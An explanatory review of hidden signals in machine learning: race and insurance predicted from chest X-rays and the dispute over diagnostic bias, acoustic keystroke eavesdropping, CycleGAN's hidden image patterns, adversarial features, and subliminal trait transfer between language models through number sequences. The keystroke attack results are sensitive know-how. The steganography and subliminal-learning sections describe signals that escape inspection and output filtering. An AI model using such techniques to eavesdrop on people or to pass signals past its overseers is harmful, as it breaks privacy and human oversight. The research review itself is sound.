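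The most influential reading came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects its readings. Oximeter readings plus heart and breathing rates predicted race with an AUC of 0.72. When the team replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements from a line in the patient's artery, the AUC fell to 0.60. More than half of the above-chance signal therefore came from the way the device responds to skin. Invasive measurements alone still gave an AUC of 0.64, and the team could not identify the source of the remaining signal. How often nurses took the measurements predicted race only slightly better than chance.

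Health insurance has even less to do with biology than race does. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour and colleagues (2020) predicted whether patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. They suspected that the network was actually estimating age, because its attention maps highlighted joints and the edges of bones.

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, designed their study to exclude that explanation. They left out everyone aged 65 or over, because most Americans get public insurance at that age, and used only X-rays with no abnormal findings or medical devices. Their best network distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. It scored 0.50 with randomly shuffled labels. Predictions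 from age, sex and race together reached at most 0.59, and a network trained and tested only on White patients in MIMIC-CXR still reached 0.70. As with race, the signal was spread over the image, although it was stronger in the upper two-thirds.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks may have picked up the physical effects of stress, poor nutrition and limited access to care. They argue that differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation, because the signal was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital. But one hospital has many wards and machines, and the study mixed standing and bedside views, a kind of difference that Lotter found mattered for predicting race. The comparison with age is also imperfect, because the demographic classifiers received age only in three broad bands, while a network can estimate it much more finely from the image. People under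 65 who have Medicare, the other public programme in the study, usually qualify through disability, so some of the signal may be ill health that the radiologist's report didn't mention. The study shows that the X-rays carry information about insurance, but not that they show the effects of poverty on the body.

A social category can be predictable in this way even if no biological feature defines it. A classifier only needs properties whose averages differ between the groups in its data. In the United States, race is associated with where people live and work, which illnesses they get, which hospital they go to and how they arrive there. It is also associated with skin colour, which affects oximeter readings. Each of these associations may be weak, and most may have nothing to do with ancestry, but a network can combine dozens of them. Gichoya's networks worked across three American collections,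 so many of the cues must be common to American hospitals. The same network might not work in Brazil or France, where both the categories and their associations are different.

### The dispute over harm

Predicting race from X-rays matters because networks built to detect disease might also pick up race and make different errors for different groups. A radiologist looking at the same image could not notice this.

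Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) supplied much of the evidence that error rates differ between patient groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, they found that chest X-ray models falsely declared patients healthy, which they called underdiagnosis, more often when the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid.

There is also good evidence that networks trained to detect disease encode race. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of Gichoya's study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained only to detect disease and predicted race from its internal activity with an AUC of 0.86. In the published article, the team writes that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". This claim goes beyond their evidence, since they did not measure any such use and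 report finding no new disparities.

In 2024, researchers at MIT connected the two findings. Everyday AI reports that the models that predicted demographic traits most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. We would expect this pattern if the models were using race as a shortcut, but a third factor could also produce it. For instance, a model that is more sensitive to the X-ray view or to body build might both predict race better and have errors that are more uneven across groups.

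Other researchers think most of the gap comes from other differences between the groups. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are eight years younger on average than White patients, and the two groups have different illnesses. A model that did worse on certain ages or diseases would show a racial gap even if it contained no information about race. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker's group at Imperial College London in which the gaps tended to disappear after the researchers controlled for age, sex and disease.

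The same group also found a gap that remained after they resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers built on a foundation model, a large pretrained network that others adapt to their own tasks. At detecting fluid around the lungs, these classifiers performed about 11% worse for Black patients than their average across groups, measured as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A conventional network trained on the same images had much smaller gaps. So the disparity can depend on the choice of model as well as the mix of patients.

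Controlling for age and disease helps to show whether race itself has anything to do with the errors. But a hospital's actual patients are not balanced for age and disease across racial groups, and an uneven error rate affects them whatever its cause.

Much of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia et al., 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers separately on patients from two hospitals. No classifier had a statistically significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital, but 107 had a significant gap in false alarms at the first hospital and 54 did at the second. The median difference between the racial groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy images at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

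Both results can hold because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group, whereas errors depend on where the scores fall relative to a shared cutoff. For example, if sick patients in each of two groups score two standard deviations higher on average than healthy ones, the AUC is 0.92 in both groups. If the cutoff is halfway between the first group's two averages, the model raises a false alarm for 16% of that group's healthy patients and misses 16% of its sick ones. If everyone in the second group scores 0.4 standard deviations higher than their counterparts in the first, the same cutoff misses only 8% of the second group's sick patients but raises a false alarm for 27% of its healthy ones, leading to more unnecessary follow-up.

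If this is the problem, a hospital can address it by adjusting the cutoff, without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter did something similar, narrowing a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate cutoff for each view. The false-alarm gap also appeared when the underlying network was untrained, with random weights, so it doesn't depend on a racial shortcut learned in pretraining. The gap remained significant in 88 of the 117 classifiers after the team also held the view and the age band constant, so those two factors don't fully explain it.

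The absence of a gap in AUC is less certain, because gaps large enough to matter could have gone undetected. In the Boston data, a typical classifier's gap had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, and the median gap was 0.06.

### Separating encoding from use

None of these comparisons shows whether a disease classifier uses the race information it encodes, and automated tools are of limited help. When Cajas and colleagues ran a set of shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of them falsely detected one every time. Of the other ten, only two flagged race on MIMIC-CXR.

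The most direct test is to remove the race signal and see what happens to the diagnoses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and six pretrained networks. They trained a simple classifier to detect disease from the numbers that make up each network's internal activity. Then they used linear regression to predict each number from the patient's race, subtracted the prediction, and trained the disease classifier again. If the classifier had needed the race signal, its AUC should have fallen.

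Before the subtraction, a simple classifier could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing the race signal lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Sex was even easier to detect (0.94), and removing it lowered the disease AUC even less. Heart failure was harder to detect than either (0.77), yet removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much as removing race. How strongly a network encoded a property was therefore a poor guide to how much the diagnoses depended on it. How closely the property correlated with the disease in the hospital's own patients was a much better guide.

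The racial gap in diagnostic accuracy also persisted when the team removed race. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups averaged 0.069, at least 30 times the effect of removing race, and it did not narrow when the team also removed the heart conditions associated with race. It followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. Some of the gap may be noise, since Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a typical gap of 0.046 between racial groups in their own MIMIC-CXR test set.

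This is the best evidence so far that a network can encode race without its diagnoses depending on it, but the subtraction removes only what a linear formula can capture. A small neural network could still predict race from the remaining numbers with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on five properties with a method that also removes nonlinear traces. Race and sex again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of that of heart failure but not quite zero.

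The other weakness is that Kim and colleagues retrained the disease classifier after each removal. A classifier that had relied on race could have switched to another cue correlated with race, and its score would barely have changed. The result therefore shows that the classifiers don't need the linear race signal, but it doesn't show that the original classifiers weren't using it. To test that, researchers would have to keep the original classifier fixed, change only the race signal, and count how many diagnoses change. They would also need to repeat the test on networks trained from start to finish to detect disease, because the study covered only simple classifiers on top of frozen networks, at a single hospital.

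## Recognising keystrokes from their sound

An X-ray can reveal a patient's race, although nobody takes X-rays for that purpose. Devices also leak information unintentionally, through physical effects such as sound, power consumption and electromagnetic waves. These leaks are called side channels, and encryption doesn't stop them. The survey *SoK Acoustic Side Channels* gives the example of a fan that speeds up while a computer is encrypting something. A keyboard leaks information even before encryption, because a microphone can pick up the click of each key.

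Spies used sound in this way long before neural networks could. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) recounts that British agents in the 1950s exploited the sounds of cipher machines in the Egyptian embassy. A partly declassified 1982 manual from America's National Security Agency lists keyboards among the devices whose sound can reveal secrets.

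### Before deep learning

*Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (Asonov and Agrawal, 2004) was the first widely cited public demonstration that keystrokes can be recognised from their sound. The two IBM researchers trained a small neural network on the clicks of 30 keys. It identified 79% of 300 new clicks from the same keyboard, compared with about 3% for guessing.

They also worked out why the keys sound different. Removing the neighbouring keys didn't stop the network from recognising a key. When they swapped the K and L keys, the network mistook each for the other, so it was recognising the key's position, not the key itself. When they cut the plate under the keys into pieces, the network could no longer tell the keys apart. The plate evidently acts like a drum, which sounds different depending on where you strike it.

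The network did much worse on other keyboards of the same model. On one, it identified only 28% of clicks, although the right key was among its four best guesses 52% of the time. Changing the typist affected accuracy much less, but the researchers tested that with only three people and two keys.

This method needed a recording of known text typed on the target keyboard. Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar removed that requirement in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* (2005), recovering up to 96% of the characters from a ten-minute recording of someone typing English. A program can learn which sound belongs to which key if it assumes that the text is mostly English, as Princeton CITP's *Acoustic Snooping on Typed Information* explains. Much of the accuracy came from using knowledge of English. Zhuang told Scientific American that the program's first guess, before any spelling correction, got 60%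 of characters and 20% of words right.

Later work extended the finding to internet calls. *Skype and Type* reports that the right key was among the five best guesses 91.7% of the time, given some knowledge of the person's typing style and keyboard model.

### Nine hundred key presses

Harrison and colleagues applied modern image-recognition networks to the problem. They pressed 36 keys (the letters and digits) on one MacBook Pro 25 times each. A phone beside the laptop recorded one set of presses, and the video-call program Zoom recorded another. The networks identified 95% of the test presses from the phone recordings and 93% from Zoom, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

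Each test set held only 180 presses, so the gap between 95% and 93% is about four presses and could easily be chance. The uncertainty range for the phone result alone is roughly 91% to 97%. The Zoom figure also doesn't show how well the method works on sound sent to another caller, because the call had only one participant and Zoom saved the recording on that person's own laptop.

The recording method may have introduced a confound. The team recorded all 25 presses of a key consecutively in a single file, and drew training and test presses from the same files. If the background noise or the position of the hand changed a little between files, a network could have recognised the file instead of the key. The errors suggest that the network did pick up some information about the keys, because five of the phone network's nine errors were one key away from the right answer. A random wrong answer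 would be that close only about one time in eight. But the article doesn't give the order in which the team recorded the keys, and if they worked along the rows, neighbouring keys would also have had similar background noise.

The Zoom result was fragile too, because it depended on how the team divided the sounds. With a random division, the best version of the network got 96% right on the presses set aside for comparing versions. When the team represented every key equally in each part, which should be no harder, no version got above 52%. The team suspects that Zoom's noise reduction had distorted some keys more than others. The phone result barely depended on the division.

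Harrison and colleagues suggest that an attack that works on one popular laptop could put many people at risk, because every laptop of that model has the same keyboard. They didn't test a second MacBook, and Asonov and Agrawal's result on keyboards of the same model gives some reason to doubt this suggestion.

### What people can hear

Anyone in the room can hear that someone is typing. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, found the space bar easy to pick out by ear in their own recordings. Individual letters are harder to identify. Asonov and Agrawal wrote that different keys sound "very similar to the human ear", but they did not test any listeners, and Harrison and colleagues report no listening test either.

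The usual claim that people can't recognise keystrokes by sound rests on everyday experience. A forced-choice test would be easy to run. Listeners would hear one press of K and one of L, then say which was the K. They might improve with training, as ophthalmologists did with retinas. Until someone tries this, we don't know whether the differences between letters are too fine for the ear or whether people have never learned them.

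Most of the typists studied in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026) did not know that a recording could reveal what they typed. Harrison and colleagues point out that people often hide the screen when they type a password but do little to hide the sound.

### Other keyboards, typists and places

In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy drops when the keyboard changes. They recorded 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards and trained four standard networks on some of the keyboards. The networks identified 88% to 95% of presses on those keyboards, but only 48% to 58% on keyboards not used in training. Accuracy fell from 91% to 50% for the network in the same family as Harrison's.

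The team concludes that such networks learn the keyboard and not the keys. Every laptop's casing colours the sound in its own way, and a network can come to rely on that colouring. They designed their own network to disregard it, with these results:

| Test presses from | Best of the four standard networks | Maurya and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboards in the training data | 95% | 99% |
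| New keyboards | 58% | 81% |
| New typists | 60% | 83% |
| New surroundings | 55% | 79% |

A probe could still identify the keyboard from the new network's internal activity 22% of the time. Chance is about 3% for 37 keyboards, so the network still encoded some information about the keyboard.

The drop for new typists looks much larger than the slight one in 2004. Typing style, which *Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (2024) argues studies often overlook, may explain only part of it. With 53 people and 37 keyboards, a new typist may often have used a new keyboard too.

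These figures still overstate how accurate an eavesdropper would be, because the team took the time of each key press from the computer's own log. When they shifted those times by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy on new keyboards fell from 81% to 70%.

Maurya and colleagues also used language models to correct the output. GPT-4 raised the share of error-free sentences from 43% to 73%. The gain may be smaller on ordinary text, because the typists' standard passage includes "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which any language model has memorised.

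The 43% before correction is surprisingly high. If a network gets 81% of presses right and its errors are independent, it should get all of a 40-character sentence right only about once in 4,600 tries (0.81 multiplied by itself 40 times). The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some of the sentences. The network may have read some keyboards almost perfectly and others badly, so that few were close to the 81% average.

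### Text without labelled recordings

Okada and colleagues returned to the problem that Zhuang's team had worked on, recovering English from sound alone. They recorded three business-like emails on each of four laptops and scored each reconstruction by

score = 1 − (edits needed) / (length of the longer text),

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. A perfect copy scores 1. Wrong text doesn't score 0, because some letters line up by accident, and the study's failed reconstructions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

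After 150 key presses, about a minute of typing, the new method's average score was 0.94. Two older methods scored 0.40 and 0.31 on the same recordings, even with a language model correcting their output. With 100 presses, the new method averaged 0.44. The older methods therefore missed much of the information in the recordings, and a tester who relied on them would have concluded that a minute of typing was fairly safe.

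The conditions were favourable. The rooms were quiet, the typing was slow enough that keypresses didn't overlap, and the researchers could correct the program by hand when it missed one. The method also depends on the regularities of English, so it isn't meant for random passwords.

Voices interfered with the method more than steady noise did. In a test with one laptop and one email, the team recorded from three metres away on the same desk. A steady hiss at 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation, left the score at about 0.97, but a babble of voices at the same level cut it to between 0.26 and 0.38. Recordings through a wall became unreliable with voices at only 40 decibels. Over a video call with the louder voices, the method failed with 200 key presses but scored 0.97 with 300.

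### Defences

The researchers propose defences at several points between the key and the listener. Asonov and Agrawal suggested keyboards whose keys all sound alike, for instance by not mounting them on one plate. Maurya warns that just changing a keyboard's sound is unlikely to help, because a network can learn to ignore the change, so a design has to remove the differences between keys. Harrison and colleagues cite later studies that used a phone's own microphone to infer text typed on its touchscreen, which had once seemed a safe, silent alternative.

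On calls, the simplest protection is to mute the microphone while typing. Okada and colleagues want conferencing software to suppress typing noise by default. They ran their call tests with suppression switched off, and Harrison and colleagues used Zoom's lowest setting, so neither study shows how much typing can still be recovered under strong suppression. Harrison and colleagues also describe Anand and Saxena's test of masking sounds, in which fake keystrokes worked better than white noise because software is good at removing white noise.

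Changing how people type may protect against this a little. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognition fell from 64% to 40% when people touch-typed.

Language patterns give an eavesdropper little help with random passwords. In Maurya and colleagues' tests, language models raised the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-like passwords, but by no more than 3 for random strings. Random passwords can still be guessed from the sound of each key. After listening to ten minutes of ordinary English being typed, Zhuang and colleagues could find 80% of random ten-letter passwords in fewer than 75 guesses, out of about 140 trillion possibilities. A second login step, such as a fingerprint or a code on another device, protects an account even if someone overhears the password, but it doesn't protect private messages typed afterwards.

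### A leak that people already suspected

Researchers found this ability by looking for it, whereas the discovery about the retina was an accident. Intelligence agencies had worried about the sound of keyboards for decades, and Asonov and Agrawal set out to test the idea that clicks differ from key to key. The test was easy to run because they knew which key they had pressed, so every sound came with a reference label.

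The methods that learn without labelled recordings also would not have alerted anyone to a leak they didn't already suspect. Zhuang's and Okada's teams had to assume that the sounds stood for letters of English, and they needed the true text to score the result.

Researchers also built all these networks specifically to recognise keystrokes, so the results are little evidence about general-purpose models that accept audio. To test a general-purpose model, an evaluator would need recordings from keyboards absent from the model's training data, because Maurya and colleagues' standard networks lost about 40 points when the keyboard changed.

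The sound of typing may reveal traits of the typist as well as the text. Maurya and colleagues' collection lists each typist's gender, age group and handedness, which the team treats as influences on accuracy. These records could also be used as labels to test whether the sound reveals those traits.

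## Image patterns too faint for people to see

A neural network can learn to produce a signal that nobody asked for. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) described a system that turned aerial photographs into street maps and then turned the maps back into photographs. The restored photographs contained details that the maps did not show. In one case, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the restored photograph. The original photograph was not in the training data, so the system could not have memorised the roof. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph the team tried, and with systems trained on other kinds of image.

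### Why the training rewarded a faint signal

CycleGAN trains two networks together, one to turn photographs into maps and the other to turn maps into photographs. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One training goal was for each output to look real to another network that was learning to spot fakes. The other was for an image that went through both networks to come back unchanged, which was meant to make the visible map faithful to the photograph.

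However, a map contains much less information than a photograph. Photographs with different roof colours and trees in different places can all correspond to the same map, so the second network cannot restore the original from the visible map alone. The two networks could do better only if the map carried the missing details while still looking normal, and a very faint pattern made this possible. The paper's title compares this to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content, although hiding information was not one of the training goals.

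The team confirmed in several ways that the pattern was there. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way lacked this texture. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the maps changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did, but smoother noise, which varied over larger areas, had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

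Another experiment linked the pattern to particular objects. The researchers pasted a tree into a photograph of a field and recorded how the map changed, then did the same with a tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees.

Chu and colleagues did not test whether other people could see the pattern, but it was evidently faint enough to escape ordinary inspection. They looked for it only because the restored photographs were too good. If the system had produced only maps, the pattern could easily have gone unnoticed.

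### Features that a small change can reverse

In CycleGAN, one network produced the faint pattern and the other learned to read it. Networks that only classify images are also sensitive to faint patterns. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples, and many considered them a sign of flaws in the networks.

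*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the networks are responding to real information. In this account, ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict what they show. Networks learn these patterns, whether or not people can see them, because training rewards accuracy.

Their definitions make this precise. A feature f is any rule that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

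E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robust if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over all the changes that count as small. A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is below zero, which means that small changes can turn the feature against the right answer.

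A simplified example shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is brighter in dog photographs than in cat photographs, by 0.03 standard deviations on average, and that the pixels vary independently. If we compared a random dog photograph with a random cat photograph, any single pixel would be brighter in the dog photograph only 51% of the time. Together, the pixels would separate the two classes by 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.98. But brightening every pixel by 0.03 standard deviations would move a typical cat photograph to the dog average. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so such a pattern would have a weaker effect.

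### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether faint patterns are useful by building training sets in which the visible content did not help. They changed each photograph very slightly so that an existing network classified it as something else, then gave it that wrong label. A person would see, for example, an ordinary photograph of a dog labeled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

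In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all the photographs of one class got the same wrong label. They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of larger photographs in broader classes. The accuracies on ordinary test photographs were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
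|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network's success on ordinary photographs implies that the patterns it learned from the slight changes also occur in those photographs and correlate with the correct classes. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and done badly, because they don't help identify the class of an ordinary photograph.

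The fixed labels make a stricter test because the visible content is misleading. If every dog in the training set is labeled "horse", a network that learned from what dogs look like would call the dogs in the test set horses. The network got 43.7% of the test set right, so it must often have followed the faint pattern instead.

This account also explains why a change that fools one network often fools others. Networks trained separately on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that the designs that learned most from the altered photographs were the easiest to fool with changes made for the original network.

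### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the experiments with altered photographs. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the results meant.

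In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the slight changes had also strengthened visible cues. For example, a change towards "plane" might make the whole picture slightly bluer, like the sky. Goh trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs using only robust features. With random labels, it got 23.5% of ordinary photographs right. The right comparison is an accuracy of 63.3%, so visible cues account for at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. Goh instead used 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. With fixed labels, the same classifier got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no sign that visible cues explain the fixed-label result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-label version partly to rule out this explanation.

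In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the altered photographs work because their labels come from a trained network. This would be a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Wallace had a partly trained network label the CIFAR-10 photographs and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels still classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another experiment, a digit-recognition network labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A student trained only on those pictures and labels then recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

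Ilyas's team replied that passing on useful features in this way was what they had proposed. If the teacher mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the student can still learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. That is a good answer, but Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels doesn't prove that the cue is invisible, since people can see a green background. The evidence for faint patterns comes from the fixed-label experiment, in which the visible cues pointed to the wrong answer.

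The most damaging objection to the paper's title came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran made slight changes to pictures that fooled one network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The usual kind of change fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on pictures altered in Nakkiran's way, with fixed wrong labels, classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and replied that they had never meant to claim that useful features cause all adversarial examples.

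Nakkiran's replication also suggests that whether a network relies more on faint patterns or visible content depends on how the size of the image changes is limited. In the fixed-label experiment, one way of limiting the changes produced a network whose answers matched the faint pattern 33% of the time and the visible content 27% of the time. With another, the figures were 24% and 40%. Ilyas's team had said that their networks relied more on the faint patterns, but in the replication this held only with the first method.

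In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the patterns are outside classification. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using four training methods, three of which don't need labels. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images using what each network had learned. Compared with networks trained on normal images, those trained on robust features gave the classifier at least 79% of the accuracy, while those trained on non-robust features gave as little as 31%. They concluded that the faint patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training. But they had extracted the patterns using a network trained with labels, so the other methods may rely on faint patterns that the test left out. The result limits claims about how general these particular patterns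 are, but it doesn't contradict the finding that they help predict labels.

### Whether people are blind to the patterns

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as imperceptible, but their definition requires only that a small change can reverse the feature, not that people can't see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, suggests that people might miss such features either because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because we can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

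Early experiments on whether people respond to adversarial images gave conflicting results. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often predict how a machine would label such an image. Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell nearly to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Many of the images in these experiments were strange shapes or had obvious alterations, so the results revealed little about faint changes to ordinary photographs.

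*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested faint changes directly. In a preliminary experiment, 38 people saw pictures very briefly and made more mistakes when the picture contained a change that misled networks than when it contained the same change upside down. These changes were fairly large, at up to 32 brightness levels, so they may simply have obscured important parts of the picture.

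Three larger experiments, each with almost 400 people, used changes of 2 to 16 levels and set no time limit. Each person saw two versions of the same photograph and chose which looked more like something else, such as which of two almost identical omelettes looked more like a cat. In one experiment, the team changed one version to bias networks towards one class, such as "cat", and the other to bias them towards a different class, such as "truck". The question alternated between the two classes, and people's choices shifted with it, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

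When the changes were smallest, people in this experiment agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a neural network that had not been used to make the changes agreed on 85.3%. By the formula for forced choice, the changes moved people by about 0.07 standard deviations and the network by about 1.5, roughly twenty times as much. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and averaged about 6 percentage points above chance across all four sizes.

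An effect this small is easy to miss. One person would need about 2,500 trials before a score of 52% was two standard errors above chance. Someone who glanced at a few pairs and saw no difference would have no reason to suspect that the changes influenced anyone. People are still slightly sensitive to these changes, although a network is far more sensitive.

The experiments don't show what people were responding to, or whether they use the same faint patterns when they look at unaltered photographs. One clue is that, in a further experiment, people preferred pictures in which the changes followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Other comparisons still find consistent differences between the two, according to the literature summary in *A New Kind of Adversarial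 Example* (2026).

### The account in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to reproduce the central result but still disagree about how much it explains. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call the theory widely accepted but incomplete. Their networks trained on altered CIFAR-10 photographs reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed wrong labels, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in 2019.

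They also estimated how often a successful change exploits a useful pattern rather than a quirk of one network, by testing whether it also affected four other networks that differed only in their random starting points. Of the changes of one brightness level that fooled the original network, 64% had little effect on the other four. For changes of eight levels, the share was 0.2%. The smallest successful changes are therefore mostly what Nakkiran called bugs, and larger ones mostly use patterns that the networks share. Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds.

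*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The features then have to overlap, and many small disturbances can add up to a large error. In very small artificial networks, more superposition made them easier to fool, and training them to resist small changes reduced superposition. In a standard image network, the researchers could test only the second effect and had to measure superposition indirectly.

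Gorton and Lewis write that there is no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that the 2019 result occurred because the slight changes activate overlapping combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. If so, the two accounts may be partly compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines them and proposes that networks trained to resist small changes drop non-robust features because these are easy to reverse and interfere most with other features.

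Faint patterns also turn up in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment on five collections in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on images of tissue, where chance was 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance was 50%. The team chose the new labels at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the visible cues that Goh described. All the images were 32 pixels on a side, far smaller than those doctors use.

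The patterns helped only on clean images. Normal training gave 89% accuracy on the clean tissue images, compared with 76% for training that discouraged the use of non-robust features. When the team blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the normally trained network fell to 25% and the other to 46%. A high score on clean images can therefore depend on a signal that disappears when another clinic saves its images differently.

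Faint patterns can mislead a network even when nobody has altered the picture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard network with one trained to resist small changes, using 50,000 ordinary photographs. Only the resistant network was right on 4.3% of them. Removing fine detail from these photographs corrected the standard network's answer in up to 32% of cases. Some of that improvement would probably happen with any alteration, because the standard network had got all of these photographs wrong and its score on them could only rise. The standard network alone was right on 10% of the 50,000 photographs, so on balance its extra sensitivity still helped.

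## Traits passed between language models through number sequences

Wallace's network learned to read handwritten digits from pictures of clothing because a trained network had labelled the pictures. Language models can also pick up each other's traits from material that looks just as irrelevant. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model came to prefer owls after training only on numbers written by a model that preferred owls.

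The finding matters because developers routinely train language models on the outputs of other models. This practice, called distillation, can produce a cheaper version of a large model, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Developers often filter the teacher's outputs first, so that the student learns the teacher's skills but not its faults. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that filtering may not be enough. Traits pass most readily when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's, which often happens in practice, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026).

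### The owl experiment

The best-known version of the experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers created a "teacher" by giving the model a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it to love owls. They asked the teacher for sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and discarded every reply that didn't match a strict format, leaving only numbers and punctuation. They then took a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", without the owl instruction, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on these sequences. Finally, they asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

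Nature Asia reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The higher rate therefore depended on the numbers coming from a teacher with the trait.

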